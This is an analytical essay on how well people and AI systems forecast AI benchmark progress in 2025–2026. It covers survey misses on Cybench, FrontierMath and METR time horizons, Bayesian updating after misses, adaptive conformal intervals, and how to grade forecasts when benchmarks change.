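The respondents' written reasons suggest that extrapolating helped. On RE-Bench, people who forecast between 0.9 and 1.2, the range that contained the result, relied more than others on past rates of improvement. Those who forecast less than 0.9 gave little reasoning, and one called the number a naive guess. Epoch AI thinks one main reason people missed on Cybench was that they pointed to how hard the tasks were instead of extrapolating existing trends.

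On OSWorld, the more cautious forecasters argued that language models are weak at working with images. This mattered less than they thought, because a system can do many of the tasks without the graphical interface. In both cases, people expected too little progress because of an argument about the difficulty of the test.

### Wrong starting scores

The misses on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified have something else in common. On both, many respondents started from the wrong score.

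The survey gave the Cybench record as 35%. The organisers didn't know that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% with o1. The median forecast implied a gain of 27 points. Adding that gain to the correct record would have given 72%, so the outdated figure could account for about half of the 20-point miss.

For SWE-bench Verified, the error was in the other direction. People who answered after the o3 announcement saw o3's disallowed 71.7% instead of the valid record of about 62%. The crowd's forecast of 88% was 16 points above o3's score. Adding the same gain to 62% gives 78%, less than 3 points from the result. On this reading, the crowd forecast the year's progress quite well but started from the wrong score.

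Some respondents instead started from 55%, because the organisers updated the reference scores several weeks after the survey opened. Others forecast a score close to the ceiling of about 90%, rather than adding a gain to a starting score, because they argued that benchmarks saturate quickly once scores reach the steep part of the curve. Epoch AI finds it slightly puzzling that scores did not get that high, but doesn't think forecasters should change their views much because of it.

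A mechanical rule given the same inputs would have made the same mistakes. Checking which scores count is one of the more useful things a person can do before extending a trend, and it doesn't require a theory of AI progress.

### FrontierMath before and after o3

The crowd's median forecast for FrontierMath, 40%, was only 0.7 points from the result, but this accuracy is partly an accident because the median combines two groups with very different expectations. Respondents who answered before the o3 announcement, when the record was 2%, had a median of roughly 10%, about 30 points too low. Those who answered afterwards had a median of roughly 50%, about 10 points too high. About a third of the respondents on the leaderboard answered before the announcement. If the survey had closed a month earlier, its FrontierMath forecast would have been far too low.

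By the end of 2024, o3 had scored 24% on FrontierMath, already above the earlier group's forecast for the end of 2025. Extrapolation could not have predicted this, because the benchmark was about a month old and every previous score on it was close to zero.

Extrapolation was no better after the jump. A straight line through the rise from 2% to 24% in a month passes 100% within four more months, and a sigmoid through the same two scores passes 80% after one more. The later respondents evidently treated the jump as mostly a one-off and expected a further gain of about 26 points over the year. The actual gain was 17 points, or 22 by Epoch AI's own measurements. Human judgement clearly did better here than any simple trend, and also better than assuming no change.

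More detailed reasoning did not guarantee a better forecast. The Epoch AI researcher who analysed the survey had expected a score clearly above 50% and thought even 75% was reasonable. About a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a model that could handle most graduate-level work should have scored around 75%. But the levels didn't separate the problems that models can solve from those they can't. A model can sometimes guess the answer to a very advanced problem from an informal argument.

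### How wide were the survey's intervals?

Respondents could also give an 80% interval for each question, and about a third of them did. The table shows how many of those intervals contained the result.

| Benchmark | Intervals given | Share containing the result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |

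Overall, about 81% of the intervals contained the result, almost exactly what calibrated forecasters would achieve. This is much better than the Hypermind crowd's record on MATH and MMLU. But there are only five results, however many people forecast them, and the people who gave intervals may have been more careful than those who didn't. The OSWorld share may also be out of date, because the organisers first recorded the result as 66.3% and raised it to 72.6% after Epoch AI published its analysis.

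### A projection about AI forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute has also published its own extrapolation of when AI systems would forecast as well as superforecasters. It used ForecastBench, in which AI systems answer yes/no questions about future events. Half the questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

Dividing the gap between the best AI system's score and the superforecasters' score by the yearly improvement in the best AI score gives the number of years to parity, if that rate holds. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, January 2026) put the gap at 0.017 on an adjusted Brier score and the improvement at 0.015 between October 2024 and October 2025. At that rate, parity would come 1.1 years after October 2025, or about the end of 2026. The paper's fitted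 line gave November 2026, with a 95% range from January 2026 to November 2027.

That was the institute's second projection. The table compares both with what happened.

| Parity on | Projected in October 2025 | Projected in January 2026 | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-series questions | June 2026 | June 2026 | May 2026 |
| Market questions | March 2026 | August 2026 | late June 2026 |
| All questions | November 2026 | November 2026 | probably by July 2026 |

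The projected date for parity on all questions is later than the date for either type of question alone. This can happen because overall parity requires a single system that does well on both types, and the best system on one may not be the best on the other.

In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41 for the hypothesis that it and the superforecasters were equally accurate. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values of 0.14 to 0.16. These figures are compatible with equal accuracy, but also with superforecasters still being a little better. The date for market questions is firmer in one sense, because Dominus found that Cassi's published score first passed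 the superforecasters' on 29 June.

A straight line fitted to a few years of scores therefore gave dates that were at most a few months late. Landing inside a range of nearly two years was easy, but the central dates were good.

People did worse on the same question. In February 2026 the institute published forecasts from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' benchmark score in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2033. Beating the score is a stricter test than being indistinguishable from it, which explains part of the gap. But the extrapolation was already public and pointed to the end of 2026, so most panellists evidently thought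 progress would slow, and one superforecaster wrote that the last bit of improvement would be "brutally hard".

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, has good reasons to doubt that the milestone means much. The human scores come from a single round in July 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters hardly updated their answers and worked largely alone, although teams usually do better. Some of the panel's superforecasters also pointed out that new systems enter every two weeks, so one would eventually pass the human score by chance.

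These objections make the comparison less informative about real forecasting skill, but they don't explain why the panel's dates were so late. A fixed human score and many attempts both make an early win more likely, so forecasters who accounted for them should have chosen dates closer to the extrapolated one, or even earlier.

A separate contest gives similar evidence of parity, but it also shows how extrapolation can mislead. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters at Metaculus beat the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points a question, a difference well within chance. In four earlier rounds, from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, the bots had lost by 11.3, 8.9, 17.7 and 20.0 points. A straight line through those four results would have put the bots more than 30 points behind by summer 2026. The trend was probably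 mostly noise, because each round used new questions, but a forecaster could not have known that from the line alone.

### Forecasts for 2026

AI Futures Project and AI Digest ran a survey for 2026 that covers benchmark scores, company revenues, how much AI speeds up work, and public opinion. It closed on 25 January and has no final results because the year isn't over, but actual outcomes have already passed several other forecasts for the end of 2026.

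The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, failed fastest. In November and December 2025, the panel predicted the best score on the benchmark's hard problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* gives the median expert's forecast as 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Within weeks of the survey closing, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 33% forecast for 2030.

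The miss looks smaller when counted in problems. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% means five correct answers and the forecast of 14% meant about two. When the panel answered, each of the four leading models had solved just one problem, and together they had solved three. With so few problems, a score of 33% has a standard error of about 12 points. Even so, the 53% that Todd reports for the end of 2025 would be eight problems, which is too many to explain by luck.

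For three other measures, it is possible to compare a plain trend with forecasts that people made by judgement.

| Measure at the end of 2026 | Plain trend | Human forecast | Reached so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 85% | 80% | 94% by September |
| METR 50% time horizon | just under 20 hours | 24 hours | up to 27 hours by November |
| METR 80% time horizon | about 3.4 hours | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 hours (superforecasters) | 3.1 hours by May |

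The human forecasts in the first two rows are Ajeya Cotra's, from January. Todd gives the FrontierMath record in September as 94%, so her cut from 85% to 80% moved the forecast away from the result. The 94% presumably refers to a corrected set of questions, since the errors in the original would have made that score impossible. Her upward adjustment to the time horizon forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* improved it. METR measured the 27 hours on new and harder tasks, so the comparison is approximate.

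The last row comes from a panel survey in April and May. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. If time horizons doubled every seven months, close to the long-run rate, the record would reach about 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The panel's medians were almost identical to this extrapolation of the older, slower trend, though the panellists may not have calculated it.

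On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. Doubling every four months would have given 6.4 hours for the end of the year. Todd had forecast six hours, and in October he thought that forecast was on track.

In all three rows, the plain trend was too low or looks likely to be. Using the recent trend instead of the long-run one would have improved the forecasts more than any of the adjustments people made. But that choice also takes judgement, because the forecaster has to recognise that the rate has changed.

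Todd scored many groups' forecasts over 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. Experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. He suggests assuming that whatever these leaders say will happen in six months will take six to 18 months, a crude rule that would have worked well. This amounts to applying a slowdown factor between a third and 1 to company announcements instead of past scores.

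AI forecasters, like human ones, tend to underestimate AI progress. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander calls the field of AI a "forecasting anomaly" because methods that work well elsewhere keep giving forecasts that are too low. In summer 2026, he writes, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year. By Todd's account, AI solved one in September. Extrapolating a benchmark trend would not have helped much here, since there is no record of partly solved Millennium Problems to extend. Alexander adds that some experts don't think there is a problem with the methods. They have a point, because a single unexpected acceleration can make dozens of forecasts too low at once, so the misses are not independent.

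### Should short-range accuracy count for long-range forecasts?

One argument for trusting a forecast for 2040, which nobody can check yet, is that the same people have been right about next year. AI Futures Project considers this argument for its 2025 survey. The respondents were about right on benchmarks, and their median date for human-level machine intelligence was 2030, which would "naively" suggest that the world is on track for it by then.

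This inference is flawed because the same good forecasting record supports both early and late dates for human-level machine intelligence. In the survey, respondents who expected it by 2030 and those who expected it later forecast the benchmarks about equally well. The group that expected it later had a slightly higher average score (0.059 against −0.014, on a leaderboard running from about −6 to 2), but the difference was not significant.

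People can also agree about benchmark scores but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that it is several decades away. Much of their disagreement is about how far success on benchmarks carries over to real work, which a year of benchmark results can't settle.

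The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants in its persuasion tournament into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This is good evidence against a strong link, but not against a weak one. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant. Thirty-eight questions also measure a person's skill imprecisely, which pulls any observed correlation towards zero. Most of those questions had little to do with AI, and forecasting the price of hydrogen well doesn't show insight into the risk from advanced AI. Comparing accuracy on AI questions with beliefs about AI risk would be a more relevant test, but so far it would rest on only a handful of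 results.

Even over a single year, accuracy on one subject did not carry over well to others. The respondents who did well on benchmarks in the 2025 survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the result was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of their 80% intervals for revenue contained that figure. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

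There is a sound way to use a short-range record, which is to ask how differently two forecasters expected the results to turn out. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × (probability A gave to the result / probability B gave to it)

The odds here compare how likely A's general picture is to be right with how likely B's is. If both gave the result the same probability, the ratio of those probabilities is 1 and the odds don't change, however accurate both were. Many of the tournament's short-range questions were like this, because experts and superforecasters gave similar answers while disagreeing strongly about the long run. The olympiad question was more useful because experts gave a gold medal an 8.6% chance and superforecasters gave it 2.3%, so the result favours the experts' picture of AI progress by 3.7 to 1.

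That advantage reflects the views the groups held in 2022, which have since changed. In the panel's 2026 survey, the median superforecaster expected AGI slightly sooner than the median expert (2047 versus 2050), assuming it arrives this century. Superforecasters had also raised their estimates of AI's impact on society more than experts had. Giving experts extra weight today because superforecasters were too cautious in 2022 would move the combined forecast in the wrong direction.

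Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, conclude that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check calibration. They recommend more tournaments on intermediate milestones. By Bayes' rule, the most useful milestones are the ones people with different long-range views expect at different times. For example, on the panel's question about 8-hour software tasks, superforecasters expect AI to reach an 80% success rate by 2028, experts by 2030 and the public by 2037. The result will therefore favour one group over the others within a few years.

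Some questions are informative only if the less likely answer comes up. For example, the persuasion tournament has a question, due to resolve in 2030, on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he does, but the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 if he doesn't, which would give hardly anyone reason to change their mind.

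## What should be made of a result outside the forecast interval?

A forecaster who gives 90% intervals should expect one result in ten to fall outside them. If every result landed inside for years, the intervals would be too wide. She will therefore be reacting to noise if she rebuilds her method after every miss, though if she ignores every miss she will be slow to notice that progress has sped up or slowed down.

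### How surprising is a miss?

In 2022, two of four results, those for MATH and MMLU, fell outside the Hypermind crowd's 90% intervals. If misses are independent, a calibrated forecaster has a 4.9% chance of exactly two misses in four, while an overconfident forecaster whose 90% intervals miss 30% of the time has a 26% chance. The result therefore favours this degree of overconfidence over calibration by 5.4 to 1.

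That calculation treats the two misses as separate events. If better language models caused both, it may be fairer to count them as one. The crowd then has one miss in three, and the chance of that is 24% if the crowd is calibrated and 44% if it is overconfident. The evidence for overconfidence falls to 1.8 to 1.

Forecast errors on different benchmarks often share a cause. Epoch AI notes that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld are quite correlated with those on the other three benchmarks in the AI 2025 survey, perhaps because all five reflect the same underlying capability. The table shows how a shared cause affects the number of misses. In the second row, a new method lifts all four records above their intervals in one year out of 20. Misses are rarer in other years, so each interval still contains its result 90% of the time.

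| Misses out of four | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 66% | 29% | 5% | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Shared cause one year in 20 | 77% | 17% | 1.4% | 0.05% | 5% |

The shared cause lowers the chance of at least one miss from 34% to 23%, but raises the chance of missing on every benchmark from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20. A perfectly calibrated forecaster can therefore do well for several years and then miss on every benchmark in the same month. A few years without a miss are also weak evidence that her intervals were wide enough.

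Counting misses also ignores how far outside the interval the result was, which usually matters more. Suppose a forecaster gives a normal distribution with a median of 50% and a standard deviation of 10 points, so her 90% interval runs from about 34% to 66%, and she later wonders whether the standard deviation should have been 20 points. Results of 68% and 90% would each count as one miss, but 68% favours the wider distribution by only 1.7 to 1, while 90% favours it by about 200 to 1.

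This is why the 50.3% on MATH was much worse for the crowd than the count of two misses in four suggests. Forecasters had thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, and a result that far out would still be unusual after any reasonable allowance for shared causes.

### Weighing a slow model against a fast one

A forecaster can put this reasoning into numbers by writing down more than one model of progress and using Bayes' rule to shift weight between them. Suppose she gives a 90% chance to a slow model, in which scores keep rising at their long-run rate, and 10% to a fast one. Then a result comes in that had a probability of 1% under the slow model and 20% under the fast one. The new weight on the fast model is

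(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 0.020 / 0.029 = 69%

After one result, the view she had thought less likely is now the one she thinks most likely. She previously gave a 2.9% chance to a result that extreme, and she will give it 14% in her next forecast if each model gives the same probabilities next year.

The answer depends heavily on the weight she gave the fast model beforehand:

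| Weight on the fast model before | 0% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one such result | 0% | 2% | 17% | 51% | 69% | 90% |
| After two independent ones | 0% | 29% | 80% | 95% | 98% | 99% |

If a forecaster gave the fast model zero weight, the result cannot raise that weight, because zero times anything is zero. In practice she would notice that something was wrong and add a fast model. But she would then be choosing its starting weight after seeing the result, and by choosing 1% or 30% she could justify almost any conclusion. It is much better to give an unlikely model a small weight in advance, even a crude model such as "progress doubles its speed".

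The second row applies only if the two surprises are separate. If the same new model sets both records in the same week, the second record adds much less than another factor of 20.

The probability of the result under each model matters as much as the starting weights, and it is hard to estimate because such results are rare. If the probability under the slow model were 0.1%, the fast model's final weight would be 96% instead of 69%. A bell curve assigns tiny probabilities to results far from its center, so a forecaster who uses one for the slow model will tend to abandon that model too readily.

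Bayes' rule also compares only the models on the list. If a result had a 0.1% chance under the slow model and 0.2% under the fast one, the rule shifts some weight to the fast one, but it is more sensible to conclude that neither is right. Sometimes the explanation missing from the list is a mistake in the score itself.

### Accepting the miss, or explaining it away

Forecasters have responded to misses in roughly five ways: counting them in full, blaming the circumstances, widening their later intervals, moving the trend, and changing the question. Counting a miss in full should be the default, since a forecaster who discounts her misses but not her successes will always think she is well calibrated. Steinhardt did this in 2022, when he considered the possible excuses for the crowd's miss on MATH and concluded that progress had still been surprising.

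A forecaster can count a miss in full without changing their mind much. On SWE-bench Verified, the crowd's median was too high, but most respondents who gave an interval still had the result inside it. Epoch AI adds that some individuals may need to change their views even if the group as a whole doesn't. Respondents who expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, so one of them could have made a serious error even though the crowd's was ordinary.

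A forecaster can sometimes justifiably blame the interface for a miss, but the miss is still some evidence of overconfidence. The forecaster discussed earlier has beliefs with a standard deviation of 16 points, but the website allows at most 8. If her beliefs are calibrated, the recorded interval misses 41% of the time. If she is overconfident and the right standard deviation is 32, it misses 68% of the time. A miss is therefore about 1.7 times as likely if she is overconfident. Without the limit, the chances would be 10% and 41%, and a miss would be about 4 times as likely, so the limit weakens the evidence considerably.

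Lifland handled this well after the Hypermind contest. He said the limit might explain his miss on MMLU, but called his MATH forecast quite poor.

The closing date is a weaker excuse for a miss. Minerva's score came out on the last day that counted, but forecasters should have allowed for late results, which are normal for these questions. Anyone who excuses a miss because of the date should also discount successes that depended on the date, which hardly anyone does.

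### Widening later intervals

After several misses, widening the intervals is the right correction if the misses fall on both sides. If they all fall on the same side, widening is an inefficient way to correct a bias in the medians. Suppose results come in 10 points above a forecaster's median on average, with a standard deviation of 5. To contain 90% of them, an interval centred on her median must extend about 16 points each way. If she moves her median up by 10 points, about 8 points each way is enough. Under the interval score, which penalises width and where lower is better, the wide interval scores about twice as high for the same coverage.

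Conformal inference is a mechanical method for adjusting the width of a forecast interval. A forecaster finds the size that 90% of her past errors stay below and puts that distance on either side of her next point forecast. The method assumes that past and future errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A change in the speed of AI progress breaks this assumption, because later errors will then be larger than earlier ones.

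Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop the assumption and correct the width after every result:

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here α is the miss rate the forecaster wants, such as 0.1, and α_t is the miss rate the method uses to set interval t. err_t is 1 if the result fell outside that interval and 0 if it fell inside, and γ is the step size. A miss lowers α_t, which widens the next interval, while a hit raises α_t a little, which narrows it.

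Gibbs and Candès use a step size of γ = 0.005. With α = 0.1, a miss then lowers α_t by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits therefore offset one miss, which is the ratio of hits to misses a 90% interval should have.

They tested the method on daily stock-market volatility, using about five years of trading days to set each interval. Intervals with a fixed α missed far too often during some periods, including for the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis, while the coverage of the adaptive intervals stayed close to 90%. They show four stocks on which the fixed method clearly failed, but report that the adaptive method did well on all 12 they tried.

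They also proved a guarantee that requires no assumption about the data. After T results, the gap between the actual miss rate and α is at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

If the method starts at α₁ = 0.1 with a step size of 0.005, the limit on the gap is 181/T after T results. After ten results the limit is about 18, which is useless because miss rates can't differ by more than 1. The limit falls to 5 percentage points only after 3,620 results, which would take about 14 years at one result per trading day and 905 years at four benchmarks a year.

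With a larger step of γ = 0.5, the limit after ten results is 28 percentage points, which is at least informative. But a single miss then lowers α_t from 0.1 to −0.35, and a negative α_t means the interval must cover every possible score. Each hit adds only 0.05, so the forecaster would have to publish an interval of 0 to 100% for the next seven results.

Having few past results also makes it hard to set the interval's width. If errors are exchangeable, the next error will be no larger than the largest of n past errors with probability n/(n + 1). Four yearly errors can therefore support an 80% interval at most, and a 90% interval needs nine.

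*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as weaker than that of ordinary conformal inference, because it holds only on average over the stream of data. The intervals could fail in every year with a breakthrough and still meet the guarantee if those years are rare enough, but those are the years people most want benchmark forecasts to cover. The method is better suited to someone who forecasts hundreds of scores a year, though even then the misses will cluster because benchmarks are correlated.

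### Moving the trend

When results keep landing on the same side of the forecast interval, the natural response is to revise the assumed rate of progress. Lifland and colleagues did this in November 2026 because METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing roughly twice as fast as before. Until then, the most bullish of them had given a 50% chance that AI would outperform the best human AI researchers before 2029. Afterwards, they all thought this would probably happen in 2027.

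That is a large change to base on one estimate, and METR said it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The group's models had given such a speed-up a probability of at most 4%. To make it more likely than not, the new evidence must be at least 24 times as probable if the speed-up is real as if it isn't, and a noisy estimate is seldom such strong evidence. The group could reasonably reply that the 4% came from a model it no longer trusted, and that its members had never been that confident themselves. In that case, the result partly shows that the model's distribution was too narrow.

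A forecast can also change because expected rapid progress doesn't happen. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote in August that he had seen fairly good arguments for very rapid progress that year, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by then. GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Time horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, faster than the 185 days of 2024 or the long-run figure of about 210, but there had been no very large jump.

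He was right to treat this as evidence against the fastest scenarios. If he had given such a scenario a 20% chance, and it had an 80% chance of producing an eight-hour horizon by August, the absence of that horizon would lower the scenario's probability to about 5% (assuming slower scenarios could not have produced one). But he would have been wrong to rule it out. By November 2026, METR put the doubling time at 3.6 months, or about 110 days, even faster than the pace he had measured.

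### Rewriting the question

Sometimes results land above the range that the question's author divided into narrow bands. This happened in the Manifold market *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, where traders bet on bands of scores. The original bands were 2–5%, 5–10%, 10–20%, 20–30% and 30–100%. After OpenAI announced o3's score of about 25%, nearly all the remaining uncertainty was about where in the top band the best score would fall, and at one point traders gave that band an 89% chance.

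Manifold opened a second market "as AI has already exceeded expectations in this benchmark", with bands at 0–35%, 35–40%, 40–45%, 45–50%, 50–65% and 65–100%. It explained that starting with 20 narrow bands would have spread traders' money too thinly. It left the first market open, so earlier bets remained in place.

The result was 40.7%. The table shows the odds for the new bands at two dates. The February figures come from a version with cash prizes, which Manifold closed early for unrelated reasons, and the October figures come from Manifold's ordinary play-money market.

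| Band | 0–35% | 35–40% | 40–45% | 45–50% | 50–65% | 65–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 6% | 9% | 12% | 15% | 21% | 38% |
| October 2025 | 57% | 16% | 9% | 8% | 5% | 5% |

Traders look excellent on the old bands, where they gave an 89% probability to a score of 30–100%, but the new bands are more informative. The median forecast was about 56% in February, far above the result, and had fallen below 35% by October. Traders gave the correct band a probability of only 12% in February and 9% in October, a little better than the 5% it would get from spreading probability evenly from 0 to 100%.

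Rewriting a question is therefore reasonable, and often improves it, as long as the old version stays open and counts in people's records. If a site replaced the old question, it would delete the forecasters' largest misses and keep only the questions written after the surprising result was known. Manifold promised to add new bands to any market where AI exceeded expectations. It made no similar promise for disappointing results, so a collection of only the rewritten questions would overrepresent benchmarks with fast progress.

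Traders also had to work out what score counted under the rules. An AI system could not spend more on a set of problems than people would need in wages to reach the same score. OpenAI had not said what o3's run cost, so anyone outside the company who updated on the headline score was relying on a guess about the cost. When one trader asked how the question would resolve if it closed immediately, the survey's organisers first guessed 16%, based on a rough estimate that o3 had cost about $10,000 per problem at its highest setting. They raised this to 24% after deciding that a remark about the cost probably referred to the whole test, which cut their estimate to about $1,200 per problem.

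### Cotra's time-horizon forecast

These choices are hard when the evidence arrives early, as Ajeya Cotra's January forecast of METR's 50% time horizon shows. Her median for December was 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon at the time, about five hours, so her median implied a doubling about every five months.

In early March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* called this forecast much too conservative, because METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. The forecast was for December, so it could not yet have missed. Twelve hours was below her 20th percentile for that month, but the result came about ten months earlier, when her median path implied a record of about 7 hours.

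The measurement alone was weak evidence. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which comfortably includes 7. A standard way to combine a noisy measurement with an earlier expectation is

new estimate = expectation + w × (measurement − expectation)

where w is the variance of the expectation divided by the sum of the two variances. On a scale of doublings, the interval for Opus 4.6 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.9. If Cotra's expectation of 7 hours had a standard deviation of half a doubling (an invented but plausible figure), w is about 0.22, and her estimate of the model's true horizon rises only from 7 hours to 8.

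She based her larger revision on other evidence. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once, including four reliably. Developers had also used AI agents to write a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months, although the instructions for these were unusually precise. She thought that after ten more months of progress at the recent pace, agents were unlikely to still fail half of all 24-hour tasks. She now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could measure it.

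She gave a reason to doubt that hours would still be a good measure of difficulty for tasks that long. A one-hour bug fix is hard to split between people, but a team can usually divide a month-long project into parts. Once agents can do tasks of about 80 hours, they might handle projects of almost any length, if they can do the parts and keep good records. One of her colleagues at METR therefore suggested measuring difficulty by how long a large team would take. If he is right, horizons measured by the time one person would need could suddenly grow much faster without an equally sudden change in the models.

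### Can a forecast be graded after the measure changes?

METR's task suite had few tasks hard enough for the newest models. In January, METR (2026) had enlarged it from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, but it had timed people on only five of those 31. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones. From May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cotra's median forecast of 24 hours was therefore above the range that the existing suite could measure reliably.

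The November update replaced much of the basis for the time horizon estimate. It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment and colleagues reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. That figure is weak evidence of how models perform on work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

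| | Horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's January median for December | 24 hours | about 5 months |
| Cotra's March guess for December | over 100 hours | under 3.3 months |
| METR in November | up to 27 hours | about 3.6 months |

Cotra's January forecast looks very good when judged by hours, though her March guess is closer on the rate of growth. The January forecast was for the longest horizon METR would report by 31 December, so on the plain wording the new figure of 27 hours counts, and it falls at about the 58th percentile of her distribution. Even if the record keeps doubling every 3.6 months until the end of the year, it will reach about 35 hours, which is still below her 80th percentile.

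The two grades differ because the February and November figures don't fit the same growth curve. At one doubling every 3.6 months, horizons grow by a factor of about 5.7 in nine months. A leading model with a 27-hour horizon in November would therefore have had one of about 5 hours in February, when METR measured 12. The February measurement may have been too high, since its confidence interval extended down to nearly 5 hours. Alternatively, the new tasks may be harder for AI than old ones of the same length. In that case, the 12-hour horizon in February would have grown to about 68 hours on the old suite by November and about 96 by the end of December. The January forecast would then be far too low and the March forecast almost exactly right.

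The best way to settle this is to run the same models on both suites and estimate how one scale converts to the other, as Costa did for an earlier revision. The old suite is unreliable above 16 hours, so the conversion has to be estimated from weaker models and assumed to hold for stronger ones. Fithian suggests reading any time horizon, especially when longer tasks are added to a suite, alongside diagnostic plots that show how well the time humans take on a task predicts its difficulty for AI systems.

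Until someone makes that comparison, growth rates are safer to grade than hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) re-ran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62. That covers the whole range between Cotra's 20th and 80th percentiles and more. Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%. The growth rate could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

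Question writers can avoid some of this trouble by saying in advance what happens if the measure changes. When a trader on Manifold asked what would happen if FrontierMath gained a harder tier, the organisers answered that the original questions would count, and that they would make their best guess if nobody published separate scores. For a question about time horizons, the writer could name the edition of the suite and state that the question resolves as "above 16 hours" if the suite can no longer measure differences between models.

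### Correcting too far

A forecaster whose last forecast was too low will be tempted to overcorrect. She can check for this by looking at the direction of her successive revisions. If she uses evidence well, she should not be able to predict which way her next revision will go. Repeated revisions in the same direction suggest that she adjusts too little each time, and repeated reversals suggest that she adjusts too much.

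Expectations for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 rose and then fell. The survey's respondents had a median forecast of about 10% before o3. Traders on Manifold expected about 56% in February but less than 35% by October, and the result was 40.7%. These were different groups of people, and a few reversals can easily happen by chance, but overcorrection would produce this pattern. For AI progress more broadly, forecasters have more often adjusted too little. The forecasts for MATH and MMLU, Todd's for 2026 and Cotra's own upward adjustment in January all moved in the right direction, but most did not move far enough.

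Cotra's March revision could fit either pattern, depending on how the two METR suites compare. She had at least quadrupled her median because of one noisy measurement and some striking examples. The fast and slow models of progress were both still plausible, so she could have kept substantial weight on each. The geometric mean of her January median and her March guess is about 49 hours. A forecast centred there with a wide interval would have allowed for either model being right.
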